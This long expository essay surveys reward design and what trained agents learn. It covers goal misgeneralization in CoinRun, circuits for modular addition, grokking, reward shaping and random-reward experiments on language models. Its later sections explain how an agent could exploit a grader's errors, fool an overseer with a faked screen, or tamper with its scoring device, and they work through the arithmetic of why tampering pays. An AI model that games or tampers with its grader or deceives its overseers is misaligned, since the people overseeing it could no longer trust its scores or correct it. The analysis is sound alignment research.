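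As an alternative, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax expected regret. Regret is the best reward any policy could get on a level, minus the reward the current policy gets. A second program, the adversary, picks levels where regret is high, and the policy trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese and always goes to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary therefore picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to it.

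Their second theorem is that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also earns within ε of the maximum reward on any mix of the available levels. In the simplest version of the problem, the policy observes which level it is in, so some policy does as well as possible on every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on average over any mix.

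The adversary has to look for high regret, not just low reward. Otherwise it could keep choosing mazes where walls block off the cheese. Every policy scores zero in these mazes, so the mouse would learn nothing from them. Their regret is also zero, so an adversary that looks for high regret won't choose them.

The experiments used three kinds of small grid-world. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents in two of them pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, where a dish usually marked the position of the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this. The share needed therefore varies by task, and CoinRun's 2% does not apply generally. Regret-based training did better in most cases. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every version worked with 1% distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. The best version edited levels during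 training and calculated the highest achievable reward exactly. It worked in all three environments at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

Designers usually cannot calculate the highest achievable reward, so they have to estimate it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest reward the agent had ever obtained on a level as the estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in the environment with keys and chests. Distinguishing levels in that environment have many keys and few chests, and an agent seldom gets a high reward in them by luck. The estimates for these levels were therefore too low, and the adversary underrated them even though the agent needed them most.

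This is good evidence that designers can change what an agent learns by changing how training combines rewards across levels, without changing the reward for any outcome. But the guarantee assumes that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, which the paper acknowledges may not hold in practice. If a grader wrongly rewarded the mouse for going to an empty corner, going to the cheese would count as a mistake, and training against the adversary would teach the mouse to stop. So the method depends heavily on the reward being correct in rare situations, which designers are least likely to have checked.

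### Different circuits for the same sum

Two networks can also give identical answers but compute them differently. The standard example is modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock, where a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers this way on a "clock" with 59 hours. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and they use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of the input.

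Earlier work had found that such a network represents each number as a point on a circle and adds the two angles, and Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Clock. It requires the network to multiply parts of its inputs, which attention makes possible. In a version with constant attention, they found evidence of another algorithm, which they named the Pizza. The network averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. If *a* and *b* are the numbers and *w* is the angle between neighboring numbers, the midpoint is

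cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second bracket depends only on the sum, which is what the network needs. The factor in front depends on the difference and is close to zero when the two points lie on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then near the center, where the slices are hard to tell apart.

The networks get around this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and when they kept three, it was 91.4%. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. As the researchers gradually moved from constant to ordinary attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched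 only at settings closer to ordinary attention. Every network in this comparison had perfect accuracy on held-out sums.

Two papers from 2025 dispute that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all the known solutions follow one template. In this template, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines the groups until one candidate stands out. The details can differ, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

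Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and analyzed two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza. They looked at groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the same disc of midpoints that defines the Pizza. They explain this by the form of the neurons, each of which computes roughly

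cos(θₐ + φ₁) + cos(θ_b + φ₂)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers. Training usually made the offsets φ₁ and φ₂ equal in these networks, and the neurons then depend only on the sum of the two points. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side learned unequal offsets, and its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard even these as closely related solutions.

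Their case against the Clock is strong because it uses the same networks as the original claim. Architecture still affected the circuit, but less than Zhong and colleagues had thought. The dispute matters less for alignment than it might seem, because there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and networks that answer all of them correctly give the same answers. The BERT copies could give different answers because their training covered only a tiny part of what people can write.

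### Grokking as a contest between circuits

Modular addition is also a standard setting for studying grokking. A network trained on part of the addition table first memorizes that part and gets most other sums wrong. Long after its training accuracy becomes perfect, it starts to get the other sums right too.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) explains this as competition between a circuit that memorizes and a circuit that generalizes. The loss −ln *p* keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, so minimizing it keeps increasing the weights, while weight decay shrinks them. Weight decay therefore favors the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a rule for addition needs about the same weight however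 many examples there are. If memorizing needs 0.1 units of weight per example and the rule needs 40 in total, the rule is more efficient once there are more than 400 examples. But the network learns the rule more slowly, so it memorizes first.

On this account, a network that has already learned the rule should lose it again if it trains for long enough on a small enough set of examples. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. The network replaces one solution that works perfectly on the training data with another that also does. Earlier work had shown that the generalizing circuit grows gradually, even though accuracy rises suddenly. Other researchers have suggested that grokking can also happen without weight decay, caused by bursts of instability in training known as slingshots.

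Gradient descent may also be biased toward some solutions even without an explicit penalty on weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Gradient descent tends to reach settings where the weights can change in many directions without affecting the loss. A circuit that depends on fewer precise weight values leaves more of these directions, so this tendency could favor simple circuits.

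Chrisman and colleagues use the idea to look for circuits directly in the weights. In a toy network that represented five features with two hidden units, they found five directions in weight space, one for each feature. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for its feature. Like the two papers on modular addition, this work analyzes networks after training, so it can identify the circuits that training produced but not when during training one circuit pulled ahead of another.

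### Path dependence and simplicity bias

If training is strongly path-dependent, the initial weights and the order of the data can permanently affect the network. If training has a strong simplicity bias, most runs will reach much the same solution, whichever one the network can represent most simply.

The BERT experiment is the best evidence here for path dependence. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that copies that used syntax and copies that used the shortcut lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of low loss, and a network has to pass through weights with a higher loss to get from one to another. Gradient updates lower the loss, so once a copy has settled in one basin, more training of the same kind is unlikely to move it to the other.

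CoinRun agents, by contrast, learned to go right whatever their random seed, and ungrokking shows that a network can abandon a good solution when a more efficient one is available. These results are compatible with the variation among the BERT copies, which McCoy and colleagues suggest arose because the learner's biases were too weak to favor one of many solutions. Small accidents can decide between two nearly tied solutions, but they seldom do when one is much easier. The length of training matters too. The BERT copies went through their training data only three times, while grokking takes long training in which weight decay has time to act. In the two-weight network, the effect of the starting point lasted indefinitely without weight decay but faded with it.

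Turner's chisel analogy requires some path dependence. Giving a dog treats for lifting its paw early in training is useful only if the treats have some lasting effect on the dog, or at least make it possible for later treats to work. If later training eventually erased the effects of earlier training, designers could still influence the result through the final training signal, the data and the architecture, but careful early shaping would be wasted.

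A simplicity bias would make training more predictable, since a few trial runs would show what to expect from the next one. But it would not make the result any better. In CoinRun, the easy solution was the wrong one. Designers also cannot tell which solution is simple from a description of the goal. Few people would have guessed that an agent trained to find yellow lines would prefer a yellow gem to a red line.

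Path dependence is a practical problem for developers of large models. Researchers can fine-tune BERT 100 times and see how much the results vary, but a full training run of a leading language model costs far too much to repeat that many times. Its developers see only one of many possible outcomes, and they can't tell which one they got from a good score on held-out data.

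## Training signals that differ from the goal by design

Developers usually report an image classifier's accuracy, the share of held-out pictures it labels correctly, but they almost never train it on accuracy. They train it on a loss such as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, and expect accuracy to rise as the loss falls. Engineers call such a loss a surrogate because it stands in for the measure they care about.

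### Why classifiers do not train on accuracy

Gradient descent needs a training signal that changes when the weights change slightly, and accuracy usually doesn't. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and gives the right one a probability of 0.30. Its answer is wrong, and it would still be wrong if a small weight change raised that probability to 0.31. Accuracy changes only when the probability passes 0.5, where it jumps, so its gradient at 0.30 is zero and the network would learn nothing from it. The cross-entropy loss falls from 1.20 to 1.17 with the same weight change, which gives the update a direction.

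A surrogate loss can also rank a less accurate classifier above a more accurate one. Suppose one classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.6 on each of three pictures. It gets all three right, with an average loss of 0.51. Another gives the right labels probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.4. It gets one picture wrong, but its average loss is 0.31. Designers train on the loss, then measure accuracy and keep the most accurate version, so they would choose the first classifier. Treating the loss as a statement of what they want would mean choosing the second.

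Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when success is rare. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, an untrained policy may never reach the door. Every reward is then zero, and the policy-gradient update leaves the weights unchanged. Designers therefore tend to add rewards for progress, although Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the field's standard textbook, tell them to use reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that Sutton and Barto break this rule in the same book by giving one agent a bonus for exploring. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

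### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Researchers call these added rewards shaping, a term dog trainers also use. Careless shaping can teach the wrong thing. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. They reported that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016). On each lap it collected rewards while riding toward the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

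Klassen's lecture slides illustrate the problem with a short road. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designers add a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip. An agent with unlimited time can get more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designers give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for situations they consider promising. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

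F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and two situations have potentials of 0 and 5. Moving from the first to the second gives the agent a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, but this comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. The two rewards cancel, so the agent gains nothing however often it repeats the loop. If it instead received a plain bonus of 5 each time it entered the second situation, looping forever would give it a total discounted reward of about 26.

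The same cancellation happens on any path. The agent gains a situation's potential, times γ, when it arrives, and loses the full potential when it leaves. Leaving comes one step later, and the discount on that step makes the two amounts equal. After T moves, only the two ends of the path are left:

total extra reward = γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

As the path gets longer, γᵀ shrinks toward zero, leaving only −Φ(first situation), which is the same whatever the agent does. So if one policy was 3 points better than another from some starting point, it is still 3 points better with the shaping added. This is the idea behind Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Such shaping also keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal.

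A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from each situation. For a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Designers who knew the exact value of every situation would already have solved the task. If they used those values as the potential, the agent could choose the best action without looking ahead, because that action would have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action would have a negative one.

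### Shaping as a different starting point

For some learners, adding potential-based shaping rewards is equivalent to changing their initial value estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents that keep their estimates in a table. One receives shaping rewards, while the other starts with the potential of each situation added to its estimates and receives no shaping rewards.

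In the example above, suppose the ordinary reward is zero and the first agent's estimates all start at zero. When it moves from the first situation to the second, its target is the shaping reward of 4.5, so its error is 4.5. The second agent gets no reward, but its estimates for the second situation start at 5, so its target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Its estimate for the move starts at 0, so its error is also 4.5. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two agents make identical changes to their tables as long as they have the same experiences.

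The tables still differ by Φ(s), but that difference is the same for every action in a given situation. Most ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates, so the two agents also behave identically. Wiewiora concluded that in such cases designers should change the starting table and leave the reward alone. He also warned that a bad potential can make learning very slow. If the starting estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task.

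These shaping rewards are an unusually clear case of reward used as a tool. An agent that never received them could learn in exactly the same way from a different starting point, even though they look like a list of things the designers value.

The theorem, however, is about optimal policies and does not determine which circuits a network learns. In the CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, designers could have used a potential that rose as the agent moved right. The quickest route to the coin would have remained optimal, as the theorem guarantees. But a policy that goes to the coin and one that goes right do equally well in those levels, with or without shaping, so the network could have learned either. Shaping could even have made "go right" easier to learn by rewarding it at every step.

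Many useful bonuses don't cancel in this way. Researchers often reward agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that such bonuses can change the optimal policy. The usual example is an agent that finds a television showing random static. The picture is always new, so a large enough novelty bonus will keep the agent watching.

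### The best reward for a limited agent

Sometimes designers are better off changing the optimal policy. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function a designer should give an agent, if all the designer cares about is how well the agent ends up doing by some other measure. They called the answer the optimal reward. Write M(h) for the designer's measure of success over an agent's whole history h. The optimal reward is

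r* = the reward function r that maximizes E[M(h)]

where h is the history that results when this particular agent learns and acts with r. The designer's own measure, turned directly into a reward, is one of the candidates. The optimal reward therefore cannot do worse than the literal one, and the interesting question is how often it does better.

It did far better in an experiment with a simulated bird, described in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010). The bird lived for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which always had a worm hidden at its end. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it. It planned its moves with a model built from experience, but the model rested on the false assumption that only the bird's current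 observation mattered, so it kept no record of which corridors the bird had just checked.

The designers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. When they rewarded it only for eating, it ate an average of 1.1 worms in its life. It expected food where it had found food before, and got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The researchers then searched for the best reward that combined eating with a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place. The best reward gave the bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, and with it the bird ate 408.7 worms.

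Potential-based shaping couldn't have produced this improvement, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Given the bird's faulty model, the optimal policy for a bird rewarded only for eating was to get stuck, so the bird needed a lasting incentive to keep moving.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues gave an agent two boxes that contained no food for the first half of its life and then always contained food when closed. The best reward function penalized hunger slightly less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). This led the agent to practice opening boxes early in life, so it was ready when food appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to children's evolved urge to play, which does not directly produce offspring. Some other reward functions led the agent to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it then failed to stop and eat.

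These rewards help because the agents are limited, and they stop helping once the limits are removed. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that could not plan at all acted randomly under any reward. A bird with a limited ability to plan did much better with the extra bonus, which in some cases helped as much as two more steps of planning. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, rewarding it only for eating was already optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

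That conjecture limits how much these results can support the chisel view. The bird's planner takes the reward function as an input and looks for actions that score well on it, so the reward is its goal. The experiments show that giving a weak planner the wrong goal can be useful, but not that doing so with a strong planner would be safe, and the agent that opened boxes instead of eating suggests it would not be. The chisel view mostly concerns networks that don't receive the reward as an input, and for them the relevant limit is what gradient updates can easily find.

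Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions for the agent with the boxes and picked the best by measuring how much food the agent ate. They could give the agent a reward that differed from their goal only because they used the goal to choose that reward. Designers can't run this search without a way to measure success.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

If the best reward depends on the agent, a reward that suits one learning algorithm may not suit another. Booth and colleagues tested this in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

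They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the real measure. Then they changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. One reward function produced agents that were fed for an average of 232,055 steps over all of training with DDQN, a common algorithm, but only 107 with A2C, another common one. Still, when they tried 107 reward functions with four algorithms, the literal measure was the best reward function for two of the algorithms.

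Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to choose a reward function and an algorithm for this task. All but one used shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the literal measure. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. Fitting the reward to the learner is sensible by the logic of optimal rewards, as long as nobody changes the learner or reuses the reward as a description of the task.

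More worryingly, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least some layouts. Most of them had set the four numbers by asking how good each state was. One gave the highest reward, 1, for being fed and not thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, since that was better than being thirsty. But a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so an agent could keep collecting 0.3 by standing at the water. The optimal policy for this reward was to stay there and drink forever. A weak learning algorithm might never find that policy but a better one would, so improving the algorithm could make the agent's behavior worse.

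### A stated reward as evidence about the goal

People write rewards that are wrong in layouts they haven't considered, so an agent might do better not to take those rewards literally. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as inverse reward design. According to Booth and colleagues, the method treats the designer's reward as an observation about the true goal and tries to infer the goal from it.

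In terms of probability, the agent uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | goal) × P(goal)

The first factor on the right is how likely a designer with that goal would be to write this reward, given the situations she had in mind. Suppose a designer has looked only at levels with the coin at the right-hand end and writes a reward for reaching that end. She might want the agent to get the coin or to reach the end. She would be equally likely to write this reward in either case, because it produces the behavior she wants in every level she considered. So if the agent initially thought the coin was nine times as likely to be the goal, it should still think so. In a level with the coin on the left, it would have good reason to get the coin, or at least to ask, while an agent that took the reward literally would run right.

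For example, one participant in Booth and colleagues' study submitted a reward that worked when food and water were in neighboring corners. When they were in opposite corners, its optimal policy left the agent hungry at the water. The reward was good evidence of what the participant wanted in the first layout but not in the second.

The method requires a set of possible goals for the agent to choose from and an accurate account of how people write rewards. If the agent assumes that designers carefully work out how rewards accumulate, it will misinterpret rewards from the many people who simply rank states. Ordinary training includes none of this inference. A policy-gradient update scales with whatever number the grader gives, whether or not that number plausibly reflects what the designers want.

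In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes a similar account of natural minds. He compares reward signals in the brain to signals from the retina. A retinal signal helps someone judge how far away an object is, but the judgment is about the object, not the retina. Likewise, he suggests, the brain uses reward signals to estimate how valuable things are, and it pursues that value. He notes that even simple learning rules can reach correct estimates from noisy signals if the errors average out. These rules fail if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sweetness is the signal for healthy food. Inverse reward design can sometimes correct a systematic error, but only if the agent can work out when designers tend to make it.

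### Random rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right, seemed to work almost as well as correct ones. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on a set of problems called MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

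This is surprising because the basic policy-gradient update averages to zero when rewards are random. If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, the expected update is the average reward times the average of ∇log π. That second average is the sum of π × ∇log π over all possible answers, which equals the sum of ∇π. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, their gradients add up to 0, so the expected update is 0. A single run still changes the model because it uses a limited number of samples, but the change should be as likely to go in one direction as in the opposite one.

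Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Programs that use GRPO usually stop pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, since the model wrote the answers in the current batch. A token that starts at 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because its probability would exceed 1, so clipping never stops it from rising. Clipping does stop training from pushing the token down further once it falls below 0.72. For a token that starts at 0.01, clipping applies in both directions. Over many random rewards, this asymmetry could make the model's common habits even more common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of program code, and on this account training on random rewards helped by strengthening that habit.

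Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B, a general model, managed 3.8%. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If Qwen had memorized much of the test, training would only need to improve its recall.

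Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both explanations. They argue that clipping is too weak to carry a useful signal and mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. They also note that the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data don't include the datasets they trained on. In their view, strong models benefit because they make fewer mistakes, so random rewards fall on fewer wrong answers. The review considers the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on a newer test, AIME 2025.

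Mao and colleagues' experiment with two checkpoints of OLMo-2, described earlier, used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the later checkpoint can't have improved by remembering a published test. The later checkpoint also gained more on average than the earlier one even when both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, which meant that chance rewarded the same wrong answers for both. Chen and colleagues' explanation therefore cannot account for the difference between the checkpoints, though it might help explain why some sets of answers are better to train on than others.

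In further experiments, each checkpoint trained on its own answers. Very early in OLMo-2's training on text, correct and random rewards raised accuracy by averages of only 0.4 and 0.5 points. At the end of that stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting level of 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Early in the next stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can reveal abilities that a model already has but doesn't yet use reliably. A model's current score is a poor guide to these abilities, since two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

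Random rewards are still a very unreliable way to train. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average gain accounted for it, ending between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average effect ranged from an 11.8-point loss to that 26.8-point gain, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that OLMo2 benefited little. With correct rewards, every run from the end of the first stage finished between 61.5% and 90.5%. Anyone using random rewards would also have to check the answers to pick out the successful runs. The goal would then enter through that selection, as it does in the search for optimal rewards.

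Mao and colleagues also prove that with random rewards, changing the definition of a correct answer would not change the probability of any particular training run. Designers who wanted wrong answers would have been just as likely to get each of these networks. The rewards contained no information about what anyone wanted, so the direction of any improvement had to come from the model's earlier training, the prompts and luck. This is strong evidence that a training signal can bring out an ability without expressing a goal.

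The improvement is much weaker evidence about learned goals, because the experiments measured only how often the models answered correctly. It may be superficial. Mao and colleagues suggest that a model might only have become more consistent in choosing among answers it could already produce. A model that tries to find the right sum and one that writes whatever a grader is likely to accept would get the same score on these problems. To tell them apart, researchers would need problems on which the grader accepts a wrong answer.

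## Whether alignment needs an objective that is safe to maximize

Almost every grader accepts some wrong answers. This matters more if the trained model looks for them. A model that tries to add numbers correctly will seldom produce a wrong answer that its grader accepts, but one that tries to get a high score will do so whenever such an answer is easier to find than the right one. The three-step plan needs robust grading because it aims for a model that pursues its score. Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that designers should not want such a model.

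### Diamonds and evaluations of diamonds

In Turner's main example, designers want an AI to make diamonds, a much simpler goal than human welfare. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a proposed plan will produce, perhaps by predicting what an extremely smart person would think of it. They then train the AI to find the plan with the highest estimate. Turner argues that if this training succeeded completely, the AI would care about the estimates rather than diamonds, and would make diamonds only if it could think of no better way to get a high estimate. He compares this to building an AI that wants nothing but toasters and then arranging the world so that it can make toasters only by making diamonds.

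He makes the same point with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. Suppose she could make her son care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgment, he gains from misleading her, and a forged school report is as good to him as a real one, but the forgery is no use to him if he cares about working hard.

An agent that searches for highly rated plans will tend to find the grader's mistakes, even if they are small and random. Suppose a grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and all the plans are equally good. On average, the top-rated plan out of five is overrated by about 1.2, out of a thousand by about 3.2, and out of a million by about 4.9. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Real graders also make mistakes far larger than a bell curve would predict. For example,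 a plan might contain text that persuades whoever reads it to approve. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader would give high scores to some plans that have nothing to do with what the designers wanted. His reasons are that the number of possible plans is enormous, the AI searching through them would be superintelligent, and real tasks have no crisp definition.

Turner has no objection to agents that evaluate plans. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is rating plans, but he wants a fun day, not a high rating. An agent like this also has a reason to protect its own judgment. If an AI that wants diamonds foresees that some line of thought would trick it into overrating a plan, it can foresee that the plan would yield few diamonds, so it has no reason to continue that line of thought. It might still fool itself by accident, but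 it wouldn't try to.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for lessons about AI safety, replied that this only hides the conflict. An AI that values diamonds directly will act on its own concept of a diamond, which may differ from its programmer's. If it fills warehouses with something that only it counts as diamond, the programmer will think it has exploited a loophole, while by its own standards it has found a clever way to make lots of diamonds. Another critic argued that an AI that pursues high scores will manipulate its grader if the grader is flawed enough, while an AI that has flawed enough values will fight people for resources.

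Both critics are right that designers who aim directly at diamonds can still miss. But Turner thinks near misses would do less damage. He imagines two fanatics, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white ones, and expects that either, given superhuman intelligence, would make diamonds, while an AI that wanted high estimates would not. This seems right for diamonds but is less reassuring for human welfare, where leaving out one important thing might ruin the result. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that removing only boredom from human values would lead to a dystopia.

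### Objectives that fail under search

Turner next observes that nobody has found an objective for any real-world task that a superintelligent search could safely maximize. Researchers have found none for human values, or even for making diamonds or for duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Hubinger pointed out a trivial exception to him. A grader that gives 1 to a single exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else leaves the AI nothing to exploit. But designers can write such a grader only if they already know what the AI should do, in which case they have little need for a superintelligence to work it out.

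Simple goals have failed along with complicated ones, so Turner reasonably concludes that the difficulty lies in robust grading, not in the complexity of human values. As he says, this also means the failures don't show whether shaping a network's goals through training is easy or hard. They are therefore evidence against the three-step plan but not for his alternative.

Christiano's looser standard, that the reward need only track human judgment in situations the agent can reach, avoids some of the difficulty. A robot arm bolted to a table, with no model of cameras, can reach few situations in which its reward is wrong, and it can't predict them. A more capable agent can reach more situations and predict more of the reward's errors, so the standard becomes stricter as the agent improves. For a superintelligence, it comes close to requiring the robust grading that Turner considers hopeless.

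Turner considers two defenses of the plan against this objection. The first is that the grader could become smarter along with the agent. He replies that the grader would then have to judge correctly, at every stage, every plan the agent was smart enough to consider. The second is that safety comes in degrees, since an agent may find one objective harder to exploit than another. He replies that this difference disappears under strong enough optimization, which is true in the limit. But the optimizer's curse is much weaker for a system that compares five plans than for one that compares a million, so a moderately robust grader could still be useful for systems that search less.

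### Tampering with the scoring device

Turner also argues that no scoring device in the physical world is safe to maximize. Suppose a machine reliably outputs high numbers when an AI is doing what people want. Since the machine is a physical object, the AI could get an even higher number by altering it.

Penalizing tampering doesn't prevent it if the AI cares about its total score over a long time. Suppose honest work earns 10 points a step for 1,000 steps, or 10,000 points in all. If the AI tampers instead, it loses 1,000 points a step for the ten steps it takes to gain control of the machine that reports its score, then receives 100 points a step for the remaining 990. Its total is −10,000 + 99,000 = 89,000 points, almost nine times as much as for honest work.

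The argument assumes that the AI can alter the machine and that it values distant rewards. If the reward at each step counted only nine-tenths as much as the one before, the same penalties would outweigh the gains from tampering. More importantly, the argument assumes that the AI wants the machine's output. An AI that wants gold coins, for example, gains nothing by changing the number on a coin counter.

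Supporters of outer alignment can reply that their objective is a mathematical function, which nobody can tamper with. Turner accepts this and says that his proof covers only outer alignment in a "literal" sense. But misleading inputs are still a problem. Suppose the function gives each plan the rating Albert Einstein would give it after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so there is no device to tamper with, but a sufficiently deceptive plan might still get a high rating.

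### Gold coins and silver coins

Hubinger once defined an objective as outer aligned if, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, every model that is optimal under it is aligned. Turner objects that "unlimited data" has no clear meaning in reinforcement learning, because the learner's choices determine what data it gets. For example, someone who likes candy and has sworn never to see a dentist will never learn from rewards in a dentist's office, however long he lives.

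Hubinger privately gave Turner a looser definition, under which designers want a model that has the goal the reward describes. If they reward an agent for getting gold coins, they want it to value gold coins for their own sake. Turner explored this definition in an imagined dialogue, which Hubinger called "a pretty reasonable representation" of his views.

In the dialogue, a person watches an agent through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it reaches the gold coin at the end of a maze. Suppose this training produces an agent that reliably goes to gold coins and ignores silver coins and other yellow objects. The reward did not single out gold, because a rule that rewarded touching any metal disk would have led to the same button presses. An AI could also have easily fooled the person by replacing the glass with a screen that showed it touching a gold coin while it really touched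 a silver one. But neither flaw matters if the agent wants gold coins, because it then has no reason to install the screen.

Hubinger, as Turner portrays him, agrees that on this definition designers technically don't have to worry about inputs that fool the grader, but he thinks they should in practice. He expects them to need more reward data to rule out silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception during training, and he cites the simulated claw that only seemed to grasp a ball. The CoinRun results support him about near misses, since moving the coin in just a few training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it.

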